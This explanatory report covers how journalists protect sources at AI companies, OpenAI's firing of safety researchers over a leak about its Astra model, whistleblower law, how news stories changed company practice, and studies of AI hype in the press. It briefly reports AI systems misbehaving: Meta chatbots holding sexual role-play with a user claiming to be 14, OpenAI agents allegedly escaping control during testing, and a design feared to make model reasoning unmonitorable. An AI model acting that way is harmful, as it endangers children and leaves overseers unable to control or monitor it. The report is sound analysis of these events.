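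Nobody has publicly established who told The Information about Astra. OpenAI's public statements do not accuse the three of it, and they deny it in an open letter described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The Redwood scientist, who has since joined METR, told the Journal that he never shares confidential information with reporters. These denials are weak evidence, since a real source would probably deny it too, but OpenAI has not published any evidence against the four. Many other people may have known about the technique, given how much ordinary staff could see, according to Reuters' sources. The deleted messages don't settle the question, since they might as easily have cleared the researchers as incriminated them.

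The motive is also uncertain. As Understanding AI notes, a company that had fired people for their criticism would have strong reasons not to admit it. But people fired for breaking a rule also have reasons to call it retaliation. Wang says her email access was the only reason OpenAI gave, yet its spokeswoman told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself. The company may have objected to something she did with the access, but it has not said what.

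Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers", Common Dreams reported. OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling secrets, while they say they discussed safety with people the company had approved. The word "whistleblowers" does not fit either account well, because neither side says the three took a warning to a regulator or a newspaper.

Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. This is hard to verify but would not be surprising. OpenAI had already fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said he was fired for sharing a safety document with outside researchers. Still, some people kept talking, as Reuters' November investigation of OpenAI's security showed.

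The risk would also be much greater for a source whom the company could easily replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how the best AI researchers, who are so scarce that some command pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, criticise their employers openly. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned over safety in September, several colleagues endorsed his concerns and kept working there.

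### The case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to look for leakers. A design that makes a model cheaper to run is valuable to competitors, and just knowing that it works can save them a lot of trial and error. Foreign governments want the same information. In a 2023 memo about Chinese infiltration, Aschenbrenner complained that OpenAI guarded its secrets too loosely, and Reuters' sources said something similar three years later. Critics who fault a company for lax security can't consistently object every time it investigates a leak.

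Secrecy can arguably serve safety as well. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying recurrent depth and taking it further, until nobody could follow what a model was thinking. If they are right, the news that the technique worked may have done some harm. This seems to be what Pachocki meant by a race. But OpenAI was about to release the model anyway, and rivals would have studied it. The report also let outsiders object before the practice had spread.

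The hardest cases are ones like Astra, where the secret is also the safety problem. Anthropic withholds model architectures even from METR because it considers them especially likely to leak. This is a sensible precaution against theft, but it means an outside evaluator could miss the kind of change that worried the three researchers.

### Contracts, and dangers that break no law

Employees of AI companies typically sign agreements not to disclose private company information. OpenAI's earlier exit agreements went further and forbade even criticism based on public facts. The company promised not to enforce them, but Bullock and Arnold (2025) observe in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that this did not change the law that had allowed it to propose them. They think a court might refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but few people want to risk a lawsuit to find out.

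According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office reported in March 2026 that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage people from reporting even when the agreements are unenforceable, because employees do not know they can't be enforced. In finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can therefore punish a firm for merely imposing such an agreement, and one firm paid $18 million.

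Most American whistleblower laws protect private employees only when they report a violation of the law, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers come from legal conduct. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that users could fairly easily get its new model to plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, releases the model and publicly misdescribes the test results. A prosecutor might find that this broke some law, but that is far from certain. An employee fired for quietly telling a government agency might have had no remedy under the law as it stood in 2025.

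Laws in some other fields protect workers who report a danger even if no one has broken the law. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and railroad workers may report hazardous conditions. Federal trade secret law is narrower. It gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

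### What the new laws cover

Three measures bear on employees of frontier AI companies, and only the European one protects people who go to the press.

| Measure | Status | Does it cover dangers that break no law? | Does it protect telling the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, for some safety staff and catastrophic risks | No |
| EU AI Act, with the EU's Whistleblower Directive | Protection for reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Mostly no | Yes, under conditions |
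| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill, still pending in November 2026 | Yes, if the danger is "substantial and specific" | No |

SB 53 has two levels of protection, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Any employee with a California contract may report that a company has violated the statute. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, may report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, and it is unclear exactly who qualifies. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law also bars developers from making contracts that block protected reports, according to the text on FindLaw. Large developers must give anyone who uses their anonymous internal channel monthly updates on the investigation, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses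 the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

Outside the company, an employee can go to federal authorities or to California's Attorney General, who has reason to want the information. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. An insider could in principle supply what the subpoenas did not. A reporter could not obtain an insider's report to these authorities through a public records request.

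In the EU, the AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements, and the AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. It also protects people who go public, including to the press, if they first reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time. They can go public without reporting first if they reasonably believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing. The directive mainly covers breaches of law, but the AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so neglecting a danger is more likely to count as a breach in Europe than in the United States. The protection works through EU countries'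 national laws and would probably do little for a researcher OpenAI fired in San Francisco.

The federal bill would cover more people and more kinds of danger than SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025. It would protect reports about a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and about security holes that could let a foreign country steal a model. Employees could not sign these rights away. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a federal jury after 180 days, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But the bill would protect only reports made to government officials or inside the company, and Bullock and Arnold say it will probably not cover disclosures to the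 media.

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but find three gaps. The bill helps people only after they have spoken, leaves out unpaid outside testers, and does not clearly treat cancelling someone's equity as retaliation. The last gap matters because OpenAI's exit papers had threatened to cancel equity.

Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, have also proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, whose own future was uncertain in mid-November (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). Congress could also weaken existing protection. The House's FRONTIER Act would replace state frontier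 safety laws with federal rules, according to a sponsor's office cited in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Whoever told The Information about Astra would get no protection from SB 53 or from Grassley's bill, because they went to the press. They might have had little protection even if they had gone to the Attorney General. The worry about recurrent depth is mostly that later models will become impossible to monitor, and it would be hard to show that this is already a specific and substantial danger. Bullock and Arnold expect that the federal bill would not cover highly speculative future harms either, and many of safety researchers' concerns are about such harms.

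### The 2024 "right to warn" letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024, said that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because many of the risks that concerned its signatories were not yet regulated. It made four demands of AI companies.

The letter's signatories asked companies not to forbid criticism about risks or punish it by taking away equity. OpenAI had largely conceded this two weeks earlier, when it dropped its non-disparagement clause, though it made no promise about share sales. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organisers, had already risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement with that clause.

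They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Companies and lawmakers have partly met this demand. OpenAI set up a hotline, as Platformer noted at the time, and reports made through SB 53's internal channel reach directors. No independent body automatically receives those reports.

It is harder to judge whether AI companies have met the demand for a culture of open criticism. More than 1,000 of their employees signed a petition in 2026 on slowing AI development, and researchers criticize company strategy on social media almost daily. But that same year OpenAI fired three researchers who had often voiced such criticism, and it will not fully explain why.

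The boldest demand was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. American law does not require this, and neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would. The EU directive comes closest to requiring it.

### How reporters protect a source

Because the law gives sources so little protection, they depend mostly on the reporter's promise and care. The reporter and source usually agree on terms. "On the record" means the reporter may quote the person by name. "On background" usually means the reporter may publish the information and describe the source in an agreed way, such as "a former employee", without naming them. "Off the record" means the reporter may not publish the information, though some newsrooms allow reporters to look for it elsewhere. Newsrooms define these terms differently, so a careful source settles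 their meaning before saying anything. California's constitution stops courts from holding a reporter in contempt for refusing to name a source.

None of that stops an employer from running its own investigation. OpenAI did not need a reporter's cooperation to question its staff. Companies can also usually see who opened or printed a document and what staff wrote on work accounts, so reporters ask sources to use personal devices and encrypted apps.

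Signal's encryption stops anyone who intercepts a message from reading it, but anyone holding the unlocked phone can read whatever is still there. Disappearing messages are meant to prevent this, and Korbak called them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. But using them can make people look as if they have something to hide. OpenAI's investigators could still see that the researchers had turned the setting on, and Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI's leaders cited it as a reason to fire them.

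Documents can also identify their source. In 2017 The Intercept, an American news site, showed the government a copy of a secret intelligence report to verify it. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed the report. Only six people had printed it, and the FBI soon arrested one of them, Reality Winner. Reporters now often strip hidden data from files, retype a document or describe it instead of publishing it. They also leave out details that few people knew. These precautions make it harder for readers to check the story. Vox could post OpenAI's exit papers in full partly because the company had sent similar ones to many people. Posting a memo that only six people had read would put its source at greater risk.

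### What readers lose

Readers cannot judge the motives of someone they cannot identify, but good newsrooms at least explain why they have withheld a name. In NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026), an unnamed Senate staffer says that officials are vetting advanced AI tools, and NPR explains that the staffer was not authorized to discuss cybersecurity policy publicly. Readers learn roughly how the staffer knows this and why they want to stay anonymous, but not whether they are trying to speed the process up or defend it.

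A source's anonymity matters little for a fact about vetting, but much more for an opinion. In Curi's article for Axios, a source close to the Trump administration says that researchers have "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer leads on policy. A White House official, also unnamed, calls the company an incredible partner. Readers can't tell whether these people disagree sincerely, belong to rival factions or want something from OpenAI.

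Companies benefit from anonymity too. OpenAI attributed its October 9 statement to unnamed "research leaders", and an unnamed spokeswoman answered the Journal's questions. But unlike an anonymous source, the company has to answer for what they said.

The best argument for anonymity is that sources would often stay silent without it. Kokotajlo spoke under his own name, but few people would risk $2 million to do the same. Anonymity is also less of a problem for readers when they can check the claim later. Once OpenAI had written in its system card that Astra was harder to monitor, readers had little need to know whether The Information's source was a worried researcher or someone with a grudge.

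Reporters can sometimes help readers judge an anonymous source by saying what the source stands to gain and how they know what they know. In a small group, these details can quickly give the source away. If a story had said that its source had read the August proposal and argued against the new design, readers could have judged the motive much better, but OpenAI's investigators would have had very few people to question.

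## What has reporting changed at AI companies?

OpenAI dropped its standard non-disparagement clause five days after Vox described the company's exit agreements in May 2024. Few other stories about AI companies have had such a quick and obvious result. A story can change a company only by influencing the people who run it or others who can put pressure on it.

### How a story leads to change

Employees are often the first to react to a story. They may learn from the press what another team has been doing, and they can object, ask questions at a staff meeting or leave. People the company hopes to hire may turn it down, but outsiders can rarely see this because few people announce that they decided not to apply.

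Directors sometimes depend on public information too. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Directors can use a worrying news story to work out which documents to ask managers for.

Lawmakers and prosecutors can go further because they can compel a company to answer. In August 2025, Reuters reported on Meta's rules for its chatbots. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the next day, and within two weeks 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety. Customers and investors could also take their money elsewhere, but there is little sign that they drove any of the changes described below.

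A company may also act before a story is published. Reporters normally send the company their findings and ask for comment, and saying "we have already fixed this" can be less embarrassing than defending the practice.

### Wiblin's argument about talent

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, which 80,000 Hours (2026) published in November, that public pressure on AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort. He says the people applying that pressure include investigative journalists, staff who object or quit, outside experts and advocates.

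He gives two reasons why it works. Many people at these companies want to do the right thing, so they will act on good criticism. The companies are also afraid that their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep the people they need. Wiblin adds that AI is moving so fast that there often won't be time to wait for legislation.

The second reason is plausible, because top AI researchers are scarce and can easily find another job. If it is right, companies would give way mostly when a story upsets their own researchers, and would care less about stories that upset only outsiders.

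### Meta's chatbots and children

Two investigations of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, examined similar issues in 2025 using different evidence. In April, The Wall Street Journal reported on its own conversations with Meta's chatbots. One chatbot, using the voice of the wrestler John Cena, outlined a sexual scenario to a user who claimed to be 14. Meta accused the newspaper of "manipulating" its products but said it would add measures to prevent such use, according to Wccftech's *Meta thought it was okay for its AI chatbot to tell kids*.

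In August, Jeff Horwitz (2025) of Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. His story, which Dawn ran as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), quoted a document that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. The document also let them give false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the document ran to 200 pages and did prohibit describing sexual actions to a child during role-play.

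Because the rulebook was Meta's own, the company could not blame testers for it, as it could for the conversations in the Journal's tests. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages about children were inconsistent with its broader policies, and deleted them after Reuters asked about them. About two weeks later, it announced that its chatbots would no longer discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. It also restricted teenagers to chatbots about education and creativity, and blocked them from personas such as "Step Mom". The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that a spokesperson admitted the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new steps "interim changes".

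Reuters almost certainly caused the deletion, but its contribution to the later restrictions is harder to judge. In late August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Self-harm, the subject of their suit, was one of the topics Meta then restricted, and it had little to do with the romantic conversations in Horwitz's story. The attorneys general had also written to the companies by then, though partly because of the Reuters report.

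### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had been alarmed by the attacker's ChatGPT account months before the shooting and had debated whether to tell the police. OpenAI had banned the account in June 2025 but had not alerted the police. The company said the activity had not met its threshold for doing so, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

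Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to explain. The company then told the government that it had made its criteria more flexible and would now refer such an account to the police.

The shooting itself would probably have forced OpenAI to review its rules. OpenAI had contacted the police after the attack, before the Journal's story appeared, so investigators already knew about the account. But the public learned from the story that staff had argued for a warning and lost, which made it much harder for OpenAI to treat the case as an unforeseeable tragedy. Ministers made their demands straight after the story appeared. It probably made the change faster and more public, but it is less clear that OpenAI would have kept the old threshold without it.

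The case also suggests that staff pressure is not always enough. Some OpenAI employees wanted to call the police in 2025, but the company did not.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Three people who knew of the effort had told Politico about it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would have required outside evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic first called these "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

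Critics who read the text thought the power to block a model would be nearly impossible to use. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court in Washington that there was an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have had to explain why nothing less restrictive would work. Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would have decided "without deference" to the department and considered how an order would harm the developer. The draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. According to Wiblin, an order would have expired after 45 days, and it was unclear whether a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction the next year would count as imminent.

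The draft would also have stopped states from requiring AI companies to disclose their safety tests, undergo outside evaluation or report incidents. That would have overridden most of California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The draft would not have affected child-safety and civil-rights laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

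Another clause caused particular anger because it seemed to take from states the power to suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Wiblin noticed that the clause was not linked to the part of the bill that overrode state law, so states would have kept the power under the bill as written. But he could see no reason to include the clause unless the drafters meant to take the power away. In June, Anthropic had written that states "should retain full authority to legislate" unless there was a strong federal law.

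Some reactions were hostile, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He also saw a case for limiting emergency powers that a president might use against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about this because in June the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

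Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) dates Anthropic's first concession to October 18, two days after the leak. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the statement at length. Cimino wanted to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He defended making the court test demanding but accepted that it could not be so demanding that nobody ever used the power. He also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the damage thresholds, which came from California law.

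The leak clearly led to this promise. Anthropic had been circulating the draft, but the public had not seen it and so had not objected. Cimino was explicitly answering criticism of the leaked text. A lawsuit or a rival's decision would not explain why the company addressed that wording that weekend.

But the promise was narrower than it first sounded, because making sure that a lab can shut down its model is different from letting a state order it to do so. Wiblin wrote in November that Anthropic still did not seem willing to leave states any power to halt training or deployment. It is also unclear whether Anthropic has rewritten the clause.

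At the end of November, Dario Amodei outlined legislation that was tougher in several ways. It included government authority to block unsafe models, evaluators embedded in companies, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Politico's reporting may not explain this change, because Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, and Cimino said in October that the company was already working out how to turn those ideas into policy. The Democrats had also won Congress by the end of November, which made a weak bill less likely to pass.

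### Stories with no visible effect

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups just days to test new models for danger, when it had once allowed several months. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, but it does not appear to have promised more time. Days later it published a revised safety framework, under which it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had presumably written the framework before the story ran, so the story is unlikely to have caused the change, but it also did not stop OpenAI from publishing it.

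In February 2026, TIME revealed that Anthropic was dropping its pledge to hold back models that it did not know how to make safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision to TIME, arguing that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone. Unlike reports that embarrass a company by exposing a secret, this one covered a decision that Anthropic had already made and was ready to defend.

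Publicity did not bring the pledge back in the following months. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, reported that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic still ranked first in the institute's assessment, with a C+. Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but the escapes of AI agents during the summer are a much more likely reason for the delay than an article from February.

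OpenAI also failed to keep its promise to give 20 percent of its computing power to safety research. After Fortune reported on this, the New Yorker put the true share at one or two percent, according to The Capitol Forum's *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*. By then OpenAI could no longer keep the promise, because it had dissolved the team meant to receive the computing power.

| Finding | Evidence | Company's reply | What changed | Link to the story |
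|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbots had sexual conversations with users who said they were minors (The Wall Street Journal, April 2025) | Reporters' own test conversations | The newspaper was "manipulating" its products | Meta promised extra measures | Strong for the promise |
| OpenAI cut safety testing from months to days (Financial Times, April 2025) | Eight unnamed people | Testing had become more efficient | Nothing visible | None visible |
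| Meta's rules allowed romantic chats with children (Horwitz, August 2025) | Internal document | The passages did not fit its broader policies | Meta deleted them and later restricted teenagers' chats | Very strong for the deletion, moderate for the restrictions |
| OpenAI did not warn police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account (The Wall Street Journal, February 2026) | People familiar with the internal debate | The account did not meet its threshold | OpenAI loosened its criteria | Moderate, because the shooting itself demanded a response |
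| Anthropic dropped its pledge to hold back unsafe models (TIME, February 2026) | Company interview and the revised policy | Stopping alone would not help | Nothing visible | None visible |
| Anthropic's draft bill would weaken state powers (Politico, October 2026) | Full text of the draft and three unnamed people | "Sensible policies", then "not precise enough" | Anthropic promised a rewrite | Very strong for the promise, unknown for the text |

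Most of the companies' concessions were easy to make. Meta deleted some passages, OpenAI rewrote its criteria for calling the police, and Anthropic agreed to edit a draft. Allowing more time for testing, giving up a fifth of OpenAI's computing power or pledging to hold back a model would have slowed a company down while its rivals kept going. It is plausible that embarrassment can make a company revise a document but rarely makes it delay a product, though six cases are too few to prove this.

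### Does the fear of losing staff explain the results?

Wiblin's explanation fits the Vox case best. OpenAI's exit agreements threatened the savings of the people the company needed to keep, and every employee could imagine leaving one day.

The theory fits the other cases less well. Parents and politicians were at least as angry about Meta's rules as AI researchers were, and the politicians could investigate. In the Tumbler Ridge case, staff objections alone had failed, and OpenAI announced its new criteria to a government. The Financial Times story was about whether staff had enough time to do their jobs properly, so it should have been a good test of the theory, but OpenAI conceded nothing.

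Anthropic's retreat could support either side. Mowshowitz rushed out *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* partly so that Anthropic employees could look into the bill and ask questions, and Wiblin also urged them to speak up. The company's reputation for safety helps it recruit, and Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a firm long seen as the safety-minded one suddenly on the defensive. But most of the publicly named critics were outside the company, and some could help sink the bill in Congress, so Anthropic had a good reason to placate them even if none of its researchers was thinking of leaving.

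OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 is the clearest evidence against a strong version of the argument. The company gave up people who are hard to replace, and it must have known that their colleagues would be upset. After the criticism, it published a longer explanation but did not announce that it would rehire them. OpenAI's embarrassment over its exit papers also did not protect staff at other companies for long, if Wiblin is right that Google introduced clauses in 2026 that gag its employees.

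Google's military work suggests that the timing of reporting matters. In 2018, after Gizmodo publicised Google's Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, thousands of employees protested and Google decided not to renew it. In 2026 the company signed another Pentagon deal, "blindsiding and enraging some employees", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Staff who learn of a deal only after it is signed have much less chance to stop it. A leak can tell employees about a decision while they can still affect it, so investigative reporting has a role in Wiblin's argument that does not depend on public outrage.

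Companies probably fear losing staff, but this seems to be one pressure among several. It works best when the story affects employees personally and the company can easily fix the problem. The people who care most about safety may also be the first to leave, so fewer employees would push for change after the next story.

### Separating a story from everything else

The easiest way to check whether a story led to a change is to look at the order of events. A story cannot have caused a decision that the company had already made, although companies sometimes announce an existing plan in response to a story. A quick response also makes a link more likely. Cimino replied within two days, whereas Amodei's outline came six weeks after the Politico story, with an election in between.

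A change is also easier to attribute to reporting when it matches what the reporters found. Meta deleted the exact passages that Reuters had asked about, and it is hard to think of another reason for doing so that month. A general promise to "do better on safety" is harder to attribute because it could be a response to many things.

Companies that Horwitz's Reuters investigation did not cover also moved to protect teenagers. OpenAI announced new protections at about the same time as Meta, and Character.ai, a chatbot company, had added parental controls the previous December, after families sued it. Lawsuits and public worry about teenagers therefore probably account for part of what Meta did. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI may have been responding to the Reuters story to avoid being exposed next.

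The effect of reporting is hardest to separate from the effect of internal dissent. People often leak because they have already been arguing for a change inside the company. If the company then makes the change, their argument might have succeeded without the leak, or the leak might have revived an argument they had lost. The second explanation seems more likely in the Tumbler Ridge case, because the staff had lost the argument eight months earlier. In the case of Anthropic's draft, nobody outside the company knows whether employees had objected before October 16. Emails from the days after a story would help settle such questions, but companies seldom release them unless a court orders them to.

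### Why lists of successes mislead

Wiblin's claim that pressure has a remarkable record is about results relative to effort. Testing it would require counting the efforts that failed, which are much harder to find. People who follow AI are much more likely to remember OpenAI dropping its non-disparagement clause than a careful article that the company answered in one sentence and then ignored.

Nobody seems to have counted how often investigations of AI companies lead to change. A list of successes overstates how often reporting works, because it leaves out the stories that changed nothing and may include changes the companies would have made anyway. Suppose, for example, that changes followed 12 of 100 investigations, and that 5 of those changes would have happened regardless. Reporting would then have made the difference in 7 cases out of 100. A proper count would require choosing the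 stories before looking at what happened next.

The people who make such lists also have reasons to count generously. Newsrooms cite results when they apply for prizes and grants, and advocates cite them to recruit. A promise may go on the list the day a company makes it, and few people check a year later whether the company kept it. Meta called its restrictions interim, and Anthropic promised only to revise a draft, so both need to be checked again before they count as lasting changes.

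A count of visible changes would miss some of the effect of reporting. If a manager decides against a harsh contract term because it might end up in a newspaper, there is nothing to report. Some stories also work slowly, by giving lawmakers an example that they use in a bill two years later. Lists of successes exaggerate how often a typical story changes something, but they may also understate the total influence of the press.

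## Does news coverage hype AI or spread fear of it?

A few memorable stories are a poor guide to how often reporting changes companies, or to its tone. Critics who rely on them make nearly opposite complaints. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on AI and the creative industries, accuses journalists of jumping from everyday concerns such as copyright to human extinction because sensational stories pay. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, concluded from earlier research that reporters tend to follow industry sources and often take claims about AI at face value.

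In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) say that a technology is in a hype phase only if journalists describe it in grandiose terms, such as "revolutionary", and also write about it more than before. They count only optimistic exaggeration as hype, but they also discuss "doomsday hype", which predicts enormously capable AI and an equally large catastrophe. A single article can therefore both hype AI and frighten people about it.

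Researchers usually measure how common such articles are with content analysis, in which they classify a sample of articles by fixed rules and count the results.

### How researchers code an article

Researchers first choose outlets, a period and search terms, and then discard articles that mention AI only in passing. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) started with 48,201 articles that matched a search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", including some about Air India. Only 8,924 of them had AI as a central topic. (Piper is Andrew Piper of McGill University, not Vox's Kelsey Piper.)

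Researchers next write a codebook, a set of rules for what to record about each article. One rule might be to record whether the article gives more weight to benefits or to drawbacks. Several coders apply the rules separately to the same articles, and the researchers check how closely they agree. A common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Vicsek and colleagues' three coders generally scored above 0.80, which is good.

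Researchers studying tens of thousands of articles often use a language model to label most of them. They label a sample by hand and check whether the model's labels match. They often report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses examples or includes wrong ones.

Coders who classify news articles can agree perfectly and still be measuring something other than hype. Counting topics shows what the articles were about, counting sources shows who got to speak, and counting tone shows whether AI came across well. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker) treats who gets a voice ("standing") and how the subject is presented (framing) as separate questions for this reason. Vox's 2024 investigation of OpenAI's exit agreements, for example, was about an AI company and relied mostly on sources who had worked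 there, so a study that counted only topics and sources might group it with coverage of a product launch, even though the tone was completely different.

### Industry-led coverage before ChatGPT

The best-known early study, *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), mostly counted topics and sources in eight months of AI coverage by six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. These ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots, according to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*. A third of the individual sources came from industry, and most of those were chief executives or other senior people. Academics made up about 17 percent, according to the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*.

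The Oxford Martin School's announcement misreported a third of the sources as a third of the articles. These are different claims, since an article can quote one executive and three critics. The 60 percent figure doesn't measure hype either, because daily news follows events and companies stage many of the events in AI. Brennen and colleagues' own reading of the articles is stronger evidence of hype. They found that outlets frequently amplified self-interested claims about what AI could do and often gave little space to the debate about its effects. The emphasis varied somewhat with politics, with right-leaning outlets stressing economics and geopolitics and left-leaning ones stressing ethics and discrimination.

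Research elsewhere reached similar conclusions. Nielsen cites a Canadian team who found that technology news was optimistic, covered AI more as business than as science, and featured few critics. He also cites a review of 30 published studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues. Most of those studies found a sharp rise in coverage, "largely positive evaluations" of AI, and a focus on economics. The review is the best single piece of evidence that coverage was too admiring, but most of the research Nielsen describes predates the boom in coverage of generative AI, which produces text or images.

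Vicsek and colleagues looked more closely at the last year before that boom, analyzing 208 articles published between July 2021 and June 2022 in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, all with AI in the title or first paragraph. Benefits were more prominent in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent. But few articles used grandiose language, and more expressed disappointment that AI had fallen short of its promises. The most common criticism, made in more than half the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Only five mentioned mass unemployment, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

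The slight lead for benefits comes entirely from The Wall Street Journal, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles and stressed benefits in 58 percent of them and costs in 27 percent. Of the other 108 articles, 46 percent stressed costs and 34 percent stressed benefits. Whether the American press appears positive about AI that year therefore depends on the Journal's share of the sample.

Some of this restraint was good journalism. The Times was right that Watson had not lived up to IBM's grand promises. But on June 29, 2022, the Journal reported that researchers thought it was time to reset expectations of AI, and ChatGPT came out five months later. The article was a fair comment on companies' claims at the time, but anyone who took it as a forecast would have been badly misled. Coders record whether an article makes large claims but do not normally check whether the claims were true, so a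 newspaper can score well for restraint while underestimating the technology.

### How sources and tone go together

Vicsek and colleagues also recorded whether the people cited had a stake in the product under discussion. They counted companies and vendors as having a stake, and also university researchers who were describing their own systems.

| Who the article cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
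|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The gap is very large, but it does not prove that developers talk reporters into writing positive articles, because the kind of story could determine both the sources and the tone. A reporter with an hour to cover a launch may call only the company, while a reporter looking into a biased algorithm starts with the people it harmed. Both explanations are probably partly true.

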